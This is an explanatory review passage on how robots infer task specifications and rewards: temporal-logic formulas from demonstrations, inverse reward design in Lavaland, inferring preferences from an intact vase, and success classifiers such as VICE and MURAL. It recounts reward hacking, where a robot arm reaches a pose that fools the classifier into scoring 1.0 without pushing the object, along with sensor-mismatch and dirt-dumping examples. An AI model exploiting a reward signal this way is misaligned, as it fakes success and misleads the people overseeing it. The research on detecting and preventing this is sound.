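| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
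| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the true ordering rules, so a robot that used only that formula broke the missing rule about half the time, as expected if it placed two pieces in random order. With δ = 0.3, the robot used the top three formulas, which almost eliminated the errors. It laid the table correctly in all but 13 simulated executions even though none of the three was the true formula, presumably because together they contained all the true rules.

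Caution made the robot less flexible. There are 6,720 valid orders for placing the eight pieces, and with minimum regret the robot used fewer than a third of them in 20,000 executions. It also obeyed rules found only in some of the wrong formulas. In *MIT helping robots perform complex tasks without many rules* (Matheson, 2020), Ankit Shah describes the robot as "hedging its bets". It could still adapt somewhat. When a piece was hidden, it placed the others first and waited for the missing one to reappear.

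### Laying a doubtful table on purpose

In the follow-up by Shah and colleagues, the robot finds out which rules are unnecessary by laying a table that might be wrong and asking whether the result is acceptable. With the two formulas above, the most informative test is to place only the bowl. If the person accepts it, the plate was probably unnecessary, and if the person rejects it, formula 1 is probably right. Placing the plate and then the bowl wouldn't help the robot choose between the formulas, because both allow it. In general, the robot looks for an execution whose probability of being acceptable is as close as possible to 50%.

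In simulation, Shah and colleagues compared this with giving the robot the same total number of examples, all as demonstrations. The robot that learned only from demonstrations became about as confident but was wrong more often. They suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made overly strict formulas look certain, as with the fork and the spoon.

Twenty-seven people then taught a real robot to lay a table with five objects. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three doubtful tables. The robot then laid three tables per person without a mistake, even though it ranked the true formula as most probable for only 16 of the 27 people. For the other 11, it had wrong or uncertain rules that happened to produce acceptable tables, so a correct table is only weak evidence that a robot has learned the right rules.

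### What the formulas cannot express

All this depends on a person choosing the propositions in advance. The MIT researchers defined the correct region for each piece and told the program which pieces each meal required. The program could not have learned that the knife's blade should face the plate unless somebody had written a proposition about the blade. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) has the same limitation, which rules out instructions involving objects or relations that nobody has defined.

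Vision-language models can now suggest new propositions, but this has mainly helped with planning. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a robot learns extra propositions from demonstrations, but people still provide the ones that state the goal, such as whether an object has been wiped off the table.

Demonstrations also provide no evidence about situations that never came up. If every demonstrator laid the table for right-handed guests, the robot can't learn from the recordings what to do for a left-handed one. Conversely, the robot can mistake a pattern for a rule. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) estimates how often each pattern would occur without the person's rules. A pattern that would occur half the time has a one in eight chance of appearing in three demonstrations out of three by luck. The estimate helps separate intention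 from chance, but not from habit, such as always reaching for the fork first.

The recordings may also be wrong, for example when a sensor fails to detect that the fork is in place. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, consider every version of a recording that differs from the original in at most a set number of true-or-false values. The learned formula has to fit at least one version. For a recording with eight steps and eight propositions, allowing one error gives 65 versions, and the number grows quickly as more errors are allowed.

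In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton grows exponentially with the number of formulas. The 25 formulas for the table overlapped enough to need only 3,025 automaton states, but the table itself had 256 possible states, which made 774,400 combinations. Each extra piece doubles the number of table states, and any new rules about it can add automaton states.

### Getting the formulas from words or a video

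Newer systems can translate language into formulas, so nobody has to demonstrate the task. A sentence can be as ambiguous as a demonstration, so *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) produces a scored set of candidate formulas. In principle, a planner like PUnS could use those scores as probabilities. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applies conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo, so that users can choose how often the translation should be right.

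*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video of a person or an animal instead. It uses signal temporal logic (STL), which works with measured quantities and time limits. For example, an STL formula can require the gripper to come within 5 cm of a cube in the next two seconds. The formula gives a margin as well as a yes-or-no answer, so a gripper 3 cm from the cube satisfies the distance condition by 2 cm.

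First, a vision-language model lists the events in the video and their order, using a fixed set of 11 propositions for all manipulation tasks, such as "near", "grasped", "released" and "at goal". If a concept isn't on the list, the model has to report the gap instead of inventing a new proposition. It then writes several formulas without any numbers. For pushing a cube, one formula describes the cube moving toward the goal, reaching it and then staying still.

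The program uses 70% of the recordings of successful robot executions to set the formulas' distances and time limits. It tests the formulas on the rest and keeps those that about 90% of the test recordings satisfy. The robot then gets a continuous reward based on the margins of the short formulas, plus a one-time reward for each new stage of a long one, so it can't collect the stage reward again by undoing and redoing a step.

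This removes the need to define propositions for every new task, but the vocabulary is still fixed. It has no word for left or right, so a rule about which side the knife goes on would show up as a missing concept. The method also avoids the growth in automaton states, because it averages the short formulas and tracks only one long one. But it does not keep the probabilities, and every short formula that passes the test counts equally. If a coincidence in the video also appears in most of the robot recordings, the method treats it as a rule.

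In four simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained with these rewards ended in a successful state 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 59.5% for the simulator's hand-written rewards and 42.3% for Text2Reward, which has a language model write the reward as code. The policies did poorly on one task, standing a peg upright. The simulator's own test accepted a peg that the gripper was still holding, but the formulas from the video also required the robot to let go. The robot stood the peg up at some point in 59% of executions, but the peg was still standing at the end in only 5%. Atasever and colleagues traced the failures to a threshold set from the robot recordings. The formula counted a peg as upright if it leaned by up to 15.9 degrees, but this peg tips over at 11.8 degrees.

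## Inferring the wishes a goal leaves out: the lava and vase experiments

People who ask a robot to clear the table rarely add that it shouldn't chip the bowls. The MIT program could learn to avoid the centrepiece because people avoided it in the recordings. Often there is no recording of the task, but the robot can still infer unstated wishes from the reward a designer wrote for it and from the state in which people left the room. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out how to use both kinds of evidence in experiments with lava and a vase.

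### A rocket with half a goal

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, gave an early statement of the general problem in blog posts on *Goal completion*. An AI receives part of a goal and has to infer the rest by watching people. In his example, the AI steers a rocket along a line to a space station, and its stated goal is to stop there as soon as possible. Nobody tells it that accelerating by 3 kills the passenger, or that accelerating by 2 is uncomfortable. But it has recordings of people flying perfectly, in which the rocket never accelerates or brakes by more than 1.

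A follow-up *Goal completion* post describes a version without the deadly setting. From 36 squares away, the quickest flight takes 9 turns, eight of them with hard acceleration or braking. The people take 12 turns, three more than they would if they cared only about speed, so the AI can infer that they dislike eight turns of hard acceleration or braking at least as much as three turns of delay.

The rocket in the first post also has dice in its windshield, and they fly off if the rocket overshoots the station. The dice stay in place in every recording, but the quickest flight wouldn't overshoot either, so the AI learns nothing about whether anyone cares about them. It can learn from what people avoid only if they would otherwise have had a reason to do it.

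One reader suggested treating the stated reward as a hint, which should be roughly right in the situations people had thought about.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned much the same idea into a calculation. In its example, a designer, Alice, builds a robot that she expects to cross lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and tests it in a world with only those two terrains. She doesn't consider that the robot might meet lava.

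In Alice's test world, a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it produce exactly the same behaviour. Her choice of the second is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The method, inverse reward design, gives each possible true reward a probability:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

- w is a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of weights, one for each feature of the world, such as the number of grass squares crossed.
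- w̃ is the reward Alice wrote, and M̃ is the world she had in mind.
- φ̃ lists the average feature totals when a robot follows w̃ in M̃, so w·φ̃ measures how good that behaviour is if w is what Alice really wants.
- β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. At 0, her choice is random.
- Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) for every reward she could have written, with φ the feature totals that each would produce.
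- P(w) is the candidate's prior probability.

The fraction is the probability that a designer who wanted w would write w̃.

### Going round the lava

Suppose Alice's test world has two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each dirt square and −2 for each grass square. The dirt route scores −6 and the grass route −8, so the robot takes the dirt route, as she wanted. Lava isn't in the formula, so its weight is effectively 0.

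For simplicity, suppose Alice could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. Let β be 1, and let the four candidates below start out equally probable. If Alice wants the first, the probability that she writes the reward she did is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88.

The robot then enters a new world, where it can take a short path over three squares of dirt and one of lava, or a longer path over six squares of dirt.

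| Candidate for the true reward | Alice would write w̃ | Probability afterwards | Shortcut | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written, lava 0 | 0.88 | 0.32 | −3 | −6 |
| Lava is terrible, −10 | 0.88 | 0.32 | −13 | −6 |
| Lava is welcome, +2 | 0.88 | 0.32 | −1 | −6 |
| Grass no worse than dirt, lava 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −3 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava because that route scores −3 and the alternative scores −6. The calculation has almost ruled out the candidate whose value for grass differs from Alice's, but the three possible values for lava are still equally probable because her test world contained no lava.

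A robot that knows this but maximizes the expected reward still drives into the lava, because the shortcut averages −5.55 across the candidates, slightly better than the way round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. It draws a sample of candidates and chooses the path whose lowest score among them is highest. The shortcut could score −13 and the way round never scores below −6, so the robot goes round.

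### Four versions of Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. They counted how often literal robots and cautious robots entered the lava.

In the first version, the robot could recognize lava, but the written reward had never been tested on it. The second version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training, but in the test world one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. This could lead the literal robot onto lava. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

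The other two versions were harder because the robot had no lava detector. Instead, it received 50 noisy numbers from each square, in a pattern that depended on the terrain. When the researchers fitted the written reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target, the results were similar to before. Many rewards fitted the familiar terrain but gave different values to the strange readings from lava, so the robot avoided it. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares as "target", and the inference had to use those labels.

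These results show that the reasoning works when its assumptions hold. But the researchers picked the written rewards at random or set them themselves instead of getting them from a designer, so the experiments don't test whether real people's omissions fit the formula. In the public reviews from NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for a test with a reward obtained from a human.

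### A vase that nobody has broken

The second source of evidence doesn't require a designer. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Rohin Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a room with a vase in the middle (this is a different Shah from Ankit Shah of the table-laying experiments). Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through the vase. She doesn't mention the vase, but she has been walking around the room for some time without breaking it. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now.

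Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she is indifferent to the vase, it survives with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If she cares about it and avoids it 99% of the time, it survives with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. So an intact vase is about 30 times as likely if she cares.

The full method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers every possible history:

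p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T, a₋T, …, s₋₁, a₋₁, s₀ | θ).

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and θ is a candidate for Alice's reward, again a list of weights on features. The sum runs over all sequences of earlier states s and actions a, going back T steps, that end in s₀. RLSP looks for the θ that makes the observed room most probable, with a mild prior towards small weights. The robot then maximizes a combination of this inferred reward and the one Alice specified:

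θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec,

where λ sets how much the explicit request counts.

To calculate the probability of a history, the robot needs a model of how Alice acts. RLSP assumes that she usually picks actions that lead to more reward and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good. It also assumes that one person shaped the room, that the robot knows the effect of every action, and that someone has listed the relevant features, such as the number of broken vases.

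### Trains, apples and batteries

In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov object to the alternative of penalizing the robot for changing anything. They say a robot asked for coffee might then buy some instead of making it, since making coffee changes the water supply and the coffee maker. The experiments compared RLSP with two penalties. One punishes any departure from the features of the initial state. The other, relative reachability, punishes actions that make other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing.

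| Grid world | Request taken literally | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Apples in a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Train needs a battery, request includes it | Works | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Works |
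| Train needs a battery, request omits it | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |

The robot with the simple penalty broke the toy train at once, because a moving train kept changing the room's state. In the apple world, the robot received no request. It saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice had picked them, and picked more. In the battery world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well.

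RLSP failed with the far-away vase for the same reason that the rocket's AI learns nothing about the dice. Alice's route never went near the vase, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot gave the vase almost no value and walked through it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to walk around it.

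The robot's inferences also depend on T, the number of past steps it assumes. If it assumes that Alice has taken only a step or two, almost any wish fits what it sees. If it assumes far too many steps, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice wants it intact. But it underrates her active goals. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it infers that she didn't want apples much.

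A more basic problem is that people don't want everything they leave behind. After dinner, the table is covered in dirty plates because people put them there, and a robot using RLSP could infer that people want the plates there. Only the request to clear the table can outweigh this inference, and only if λ is large enough. If λ is too large, the robot no longer takes the vase into account. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot notice such conflicts and ask Alice. They also suggest separating her task from the things she wanted to leave unchanged, perhaps by observing many people with different tasks, since most of them want vases left whole.

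### What the calculation costs

Both methods require a lot of computation. For inverse reward design, Z(w) covers every reward the designer could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either used a sample of these rewards or took a shortcut, in which the robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training world, pretends that Alice demonstrated this behaviour β times, and applies a standard method for learning from demonstrations. RLSP sums over histories step by step, which is feasible for a small grid but not for a kitchen, because it requires a list of every possible state of the room.

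In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the list with neural networks. One network predicts which action came just before a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. Together they produce plausible pasts one step at a time. The program then simulates forward from the start of each past, choosing actions based on its current estimate of the reward. If the simulated past contains an intact vase but the forward run breaks it, the program lowers the reward for broken vases.

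This version, Deep RLSP, worked on simulated robots with continuous movement. From a single snapshot of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. It did less well at running. Given ten snapshots of the cheetah running backward, it scored 7,917 points, while the policy that produced the snapshots scored 13,361. A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for resembling the average snapshot, scored 12,829. The snapshots included the speed of each joint, which probably provides most of the information about how to run.

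So the simulated past helps with some skills and is unnecessary for others. Lindner and colleagues also had trouble training the networks that simulate backward in time, and they went back at most ten steps, far too few to cover the history of a living room. Training several networks and then simulating demonstrations takes more computation than learning from real demonstrations. Their snapshots came from trained policies, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can infer preferences from a room shared by people who disagree about how to arrange the furniture.

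### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer's errors as random, and more frequent when β is low, but acknowledge that real designers may err systematically. RLSP has the same difficulty with Alice's habits, which it can mistake for preferences, much as the table-laying program wrongly inferred a rule that the fork must go down before the spoon.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with a common problem, that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget about the distance to a person. The model has a separate β for each feature instead of one for the whole teacher. The robot uses how much each feature varies across the demonstrations to work out which ones the teacher controlled carefully and which ones they neglected. It keeps what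 it learned about the laptop and treats the distance to the person as unknown.

This covers wishes left out through inattention, but not those left out because of false beliefs. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who tells a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The customer doesn't specify a card or date because they wrongly assume the chatbot will use a credit card at the end of the month. Instead, it empties the checking account at once, and the customer has to pay overdraft fees.

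Another approach is to help designers leave less out. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) guides them step by step from their objectives to the terms of the reward, then uses their choices between options to narrow down the weights. It can still miss an objective the designer never thinks of, as Alice never thought of lava.

### When caution stops the robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, because both are unfamiliar. It could also fail to move at all, because worst-case planning depends on which behaviour is given a score of zero. If standing still scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot moves only when no candidate gives the move a negative score, and with enough candidates at least one nearly always does. The researchers got the best results by setting zero at the robot's average behaviour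 in training, so that it fell back on that behaviour instead of standing still.

They expected that the robot would eventually have to ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it asks the designer to compare reward functions and uses each answer to update how likely it considers each possible reward function. Merker and colleagues have the robot show a person two movements and ask which is better. The robot is unsure only about the neglected features, so the most informative pair differs only in those, such as how close the cup comes to the person. The robot also tells the person which features to concentrate on. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, starting from this corrected picture of the teacher gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method. In a user study, correcting the picture and telling people what to concentrate on each helped, and doing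 both helped more.

This makes caution much less of a drawback, but only if somebody is there to answer when the robot encounters lava.

### Wishes about things nobody listed

All these methods assign weights to a list of features, so they can't account for a wish about anything not on the list. If the robot in Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wants. Deep RLSP replaces the hand-written list with features learned from the robot's own experience. But Lindner and colleagues couldn't learn the features from the snapshot itself, because a single state contains too little information. The program might have inferred that Alice wanted only that exact state.

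Armstrong suggested that an AI could guess a missing feature when people's behaviour makes no sense without it, then ask them whether the guess is right. For the rocket, "accelerates by 2 in either direction" would be a good guess. He worried that there are far too many possible features to try, so the AI needs some idea of which are likely to matter.

Language models can now supply that idea. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with an instruction and uses a language model to determine which parts of the scene matter when the instruction is vague. Merker and colleagues ask a language model how likely each feature is to be irrelevant, so that the robot doesn't conclude from a few demonstrations that the person cares about a nearby apple. In both cases, the language model helps fill a gap in inverse reward design, whose calculation could not separate the three opinions about lava in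 the example, so their probabilities came entirely from the prior. A language model is trained on text about both lava and gold, and could give them very different priors.

It is less clear how far to trust such a prior. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple-looking requests with unstated requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy or avoiding irreversible damage. The models could discover what mattered by exploring a simulated environment. In February 2026, the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The strongest models have improved since, but these are the kinds of wishes that people most expect others to understand.

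Sikes and Sreedharan ran a narrower test. They gave language models a planning problem, part of a person's goal, and the plan that the person wrongly expected the robot to follow. The models had to name the goal's missing conditions. Among the models with mostly complete results, Qwen3.5-27B did best, finding between 44% and 75% of the missing conditions, depending on the type of problem. It found all of them, without adding any false ones, in 15% to 56% of cases. The researchers had chosen which conditions to remove at random, so common sense was little help and the models had to reason from the plan. None of the models asked questions unless told to. When the researchers told them to ask, and another language model answered in the person's place, the results improved greatly for some types of problem.

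## Learning to recognise success from pictures of the finished task

Recognizing a finished job is often easier than listing everything that makes it finished. For example, a cloth lying neatly over a box is easy to photograph but hard to define in terms of camera pixels. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used such photographs to teach robots. A program learned to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, and its output became the robot's reward. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes how a robot collected this reward without doing the task, and how the researchers responded.

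### A classifier as the reward

Until then, most researchers who trained real robots by trial and error had built a way of measuring success for each task, such as a thermal camera to track liquids. A success classifier needs only the robot's ordinary camera. It is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs the probability that the task is finished. In the simplest version, a person supplies positive examples (pictures of the finished task) and negative examples (pictures of anything else). The robot then practises with the reward

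r(s) = log p(e = 1 | s),

where s is the current picture and e = 1 means that the task is finished. The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, −2.3 at a probability of 10%, and lower still below that.

A set of pictures can also convey more than a single goal picture. In one of Singh's tasks, a robot had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf. A reward for matching one picture would treat most of those slots as wrong, but a classifier can learn from several pictures that any empty slot will do.

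### The arm that scored 1.0

In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm learned to move into an odd position where the classifier output 1.0, although the object was not on the marker.

Training had determined the classifier's output only for pictures like its examples, and none of the negative examples showed the arm in that position. For unfamiliar pictures the output can be almost anything, and a few will score highly by accident. Reinforcement learning searches for high rewards, so it leads the robot to those pictures, which a robot moving at random would rarely reach. A classifier that labels 99% of random pictures correctly can therefore still be a bad reward.

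Singh points out that the negative examples would have to cover everything the robot might do. A person can't anticipate all of that, and recording random movements isn't enough either, because a robot that has practised goes to places random movement rarely reaches. Giving the reward only when the classifier is very confident wouldn't help, because its output in this case was already at the maximum.

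### Using the robot's own attempts as negatives

The remedy came from Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, or VICE. The person supplies only examples of success, and training repeats three steps:

1. The robot practises with the current classifier as its reward.
2. The program adds the states the robot visited to the negative examples.
3. The program retrains the classifier to separate the person's examples from the robot's states.

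If the arm finds a position that wrongly scores 1.0, it will go there often. Pictures of the arm in that position then become negative examples, and the next classifier gives them a low score. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, another learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. In VICE, the robot's policy takes the place of the network that produces images.

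Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, give a simplified version that works well with pictures. The classifier C is trained to maximize

E_success[log C(s)] + E_visited[log(1 − C(s))],

where the first average runs over the person's examples and the second over the states the robot visited. The robot's reward is

r(s) = log C(s) − log(1 − C(s)).

To see what this reward encourages, let g(s) be the share of the success examples that show state s, and v(s) the share of the robot's visited states that do. If training uses equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

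C(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + v(s)),

and the reward becomes log g(s) − log v(s). Averaged over the robot's own states, this is

Σ v(s) log(g(s) / v(s)),

which is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its highest possible value is 0, which the robot reaches when its states are distributed exactly like the examples. In other words, training pushes the robot to produce pictures that nobody could tell from the person's. It can't fully get there, because every attempt begins with the task unfinished. (The original version by Fu and colleagues also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose each action.)

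### Why the robot's successes don't spoil the classifier

VICE labels every state the robot visits as negative, even successful ones, so it mislabels more successes as the robot improves. According to a lecture on Stanford's *Reward Learning* (2025), the classifier will still output at least 0.5 for successful states as long as each training batch contains equal numbers of positives and negatives.

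The formula for C shows why. Suppose, for simplicity, that all successes look alike, so g is 1 for a success. If half the robot's pictures show success, v is 0.5 and C is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Failures have a g of 0, so they score 0 however often the robot visits them. The last column shows the result when the program trains on 80 success pictures and 8,000 pictures from the robot without balancing the classes.

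| Robot's pictures that show success | Score for success, equal numbers | Score for success, 80 against 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.01 |

If the classes aren't balanced, success still scores higher than failure in theory, but a real network may not reliably separate 0.01 from 0. Later systems routinely balance them. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) samples equal numbers from each class, and *REBOOT* (2023), which trains a robot hand, uses batches of 256 goal pictures and 256 of the robot's own.

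The guarantee of 0.5 depends on successes looking alike. Suppose the examples show a book in each of four slots equally often, and half the robot's pictures show it in the left slot. The score for the left slot is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 0.33. That is still far above the score for a failure, but below the score for the slots the robot has used less often. The reward would therefore draw the robot towards those slots, even though the person would be just as happy with the left one.

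Unlike an ordinary success detector's score, this classifier's score for the same finished task falls from nearly 1 towards 0.5 as the robot improves, so a falling reward can be a sign of progress. A robot that used the final classifier to decide when to stop would need a different threshold than it would with the first classifier.

### VICE against a fixed classifier

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier on three simulated tasks. The fixed classifier's negative examples came from random movement. In the tasks, a dot had to get through a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a goal. The researchers also tested a true yes-or-no reward, which was 1 whenever the robot or the cylinder was in the goal region. The results are final distances from the goal, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

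| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended up almost as far from its goal as it had started. Surprisingly, VICE did better than the true reward on two of the three tasks. The true reward was sparse, while the VICE classifier gave higher scores to states that looked more like success. The ant's results with the true reward varied widely between runs, so the evidence from the pushing task is firmer. In that task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written reward based on the cylinder's exact position, which a real robot usually wouldn't know.

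The researchers also let the designer choose whether the task should be finished at every moment or at least once. For the second option, the chance of success from time t onward is

P(t) = p(t) + (1 − p(t)) × P(t + 1),

where p(t) is the chance that the task is finished at time t. If that is 20% now and the chance of finishing later is 50%, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Once the robot is sure to have finished, doing it again adds nothing. This addresses an old textbook example, a vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt on the floor so that it can earn its reward for picking it up again. On the three tasks here, the choice made little difference to VICE's results.

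### Asking about a few pictures

VICE removed the need for negative examples but required hundreds or thousands of positive ones. Arranging and photographing a finished task that many times might be more work than building a sensor. Singh's 2019 method started with about 80 pictures. As the robot practised, it occasionally showed a person a picture from its own attempts and asked whether the task was finished.

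The program used the classifier's probabilities to choose which pictures to ask the person about. Pictures with a high probability of success are especially useful. If the person says yes, the program gains a new success example, perhaps one that looks different from the original 80. If the person says no, the program has found an error that the robot could have exploited. The person labelled only a tiny fraction of the pictures, rather than labelling every one, which would have amounted to giving out the reward by hand.

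Singh reports three tasks on a real robot, all learned directly from camera images.

| Task | What counted as success | Practice time | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | The mug is on a white coaster | Just over 1 hour | 25 |
| Draping | The cloth lies over a box without wrinkles | Under 4 hours | Fewer than 75 |
| Bookshelf | The book is in any empty slot | Under 4 hours | Fewer than 75 |

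The draping task is the best evidence for the method. For comparison, the researchers rewarded the robot for bringing its gripper close to the right final position, and it moved the gripper there in a straight line, which cannot drape the cloth properly. They used the gripper's position because the robot knows it without a camera, but the person cared about the cloth. On the bookshelf task, the robot usually chose the slot nearest to where it started, so it had not just learned to copy one of the pictures.

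A few questions seem to have replaced thousands of pictures. Pushing took 10,000 success examples in the earlier simulation, and about 80 pictures and 25 answers here. But the task, the robot and the learning algorithm had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the questions.

### A new goal from five pictures

Eighty pictures of a mug on a coaster may have more in common than the person intends. If the coaster is always near the edge of the table, the classifier may learn to treat the edge as part of the goal. If the arm is always in the same place, the classifier may learn to rely on the arm, which would make failures like the one with the green object more likely.

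In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), Xie, Singh and colleagues used other tasks to teach a classifier which details usually matter. They photographed pairs of objects in many arrangements, which gave them 122 tasks such as "the first object is to the left of the second", each with about 25 positive and 45 negative examples. They put the arm in a random position in each picture so that its position would be unrelated to success.

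The program then used meta-learning to prepare the network to learn new goals from a few pictures. It took one of the 122 tasks, adjusted the network slightly using a few pictures of success, and tested the adjusted network on other pictures of the same task, including failures. It then changed the network's starting point so that the same small adjustment would work better next time. After this training, five pictures of a fork to the right of a plate were enough to produce a classifier for that goal.

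A real robot arm succeeded at arranging new objects substantially more often with the classifier than with a measure of how closely the scene resembled a goal picture. In a simulated navigation task, the robot reached the right object in 77.8% of attempts with the classifier, compared with 33% when the reward was based on comparing pixels and 44% when it was based on comparing compressed versions of the pictures.

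The classifier did not change while the robot practised, so the robot could still exploit it. To limit this, Xie and colleagues gave no reward when the classifier's confidence was below a threshold. But when they trained a simulated gripper to arrange a rope into a given shape, most of the poor results came from policies that the classifier scored highly even though the rope was in the wrong shape. They suggested also retraining the classifier as VICE does, which would combine the need for fewer pictures from the person with the use of negative examples from the robot.

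### Rewarding places the robot hasn't tried

VICE can also fail because its classifier rules out too much. For example, a robot might have to follow a zigzag path through a maze to the bottom right corner. All the places it has visited are negative examples, so an accurate classifier gives them all a score close to 0, and the scores don't show the robot which way to go. Smoothing the classifier's output gives higher scores to places near the goal, but these include places on the wrong side of the last wall, so the robot goes there and stays.

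Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, changed how the classifier handles places it knows little about. To score a place, their method adds it to the training data as a success and fits one classifier, then adds it as a failure and fits another. If p₁ is the first classifier's probability of success there and p₀ the second's probability of failure, the reward is

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀).

For a place unlike any in the data, both labels are easy to fit, so the reward is about 0.5. For a place that the robot has often visited without success, the first classifier has to contradict many examples, and the reward is low. If the classifier treats every place separately, the reward works out exactly as

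r = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2),

where G is the number of success examples at that place and N the number of visits. A place with no success examples scores 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98, so the robot keeps moving on to places it hasn't tried.

On its own, that would send the robot everywhere. But a neural network doesn't score each place separately, and places that resemble the success examples keep a higher score, so the robot explores mainly in promising directions. By the end of training, it had covered only about 70% of the maze.

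Fitting two classifiers for every score is slow. According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), a thousand steps of practice took about four hours, and training one robot would have taken over a month. The researchers again used meta-learning, this time to train a network that needs only one small adjustment per label, which made scoring about 400 times faster. MURAL learned faster than VICE on two mazes and five simulated robot tasks. Li and colleagues did not test it on a real robot, where exploring unfamiliar places could break something.

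### Success classifiers on real robots today

Researchers continued to train robots with VICE for several years. Sharma and colleagues used the last frames of demonstrations as success examples, so people didn't have to take separate photographs. They found that telling the robot's pictures from a person's is much easier than doing the task, so an unrestrained classifier soon gives the robot almost no useful reward. They made the classification harder, for instance by randomly cropping and blending the pictures. In one of their results, cited in the Stanford lecture, a robot given 50 demonstrations succeeded 26% of the time when it only imitated them and 62% of the time when it also practised with the learned reward.

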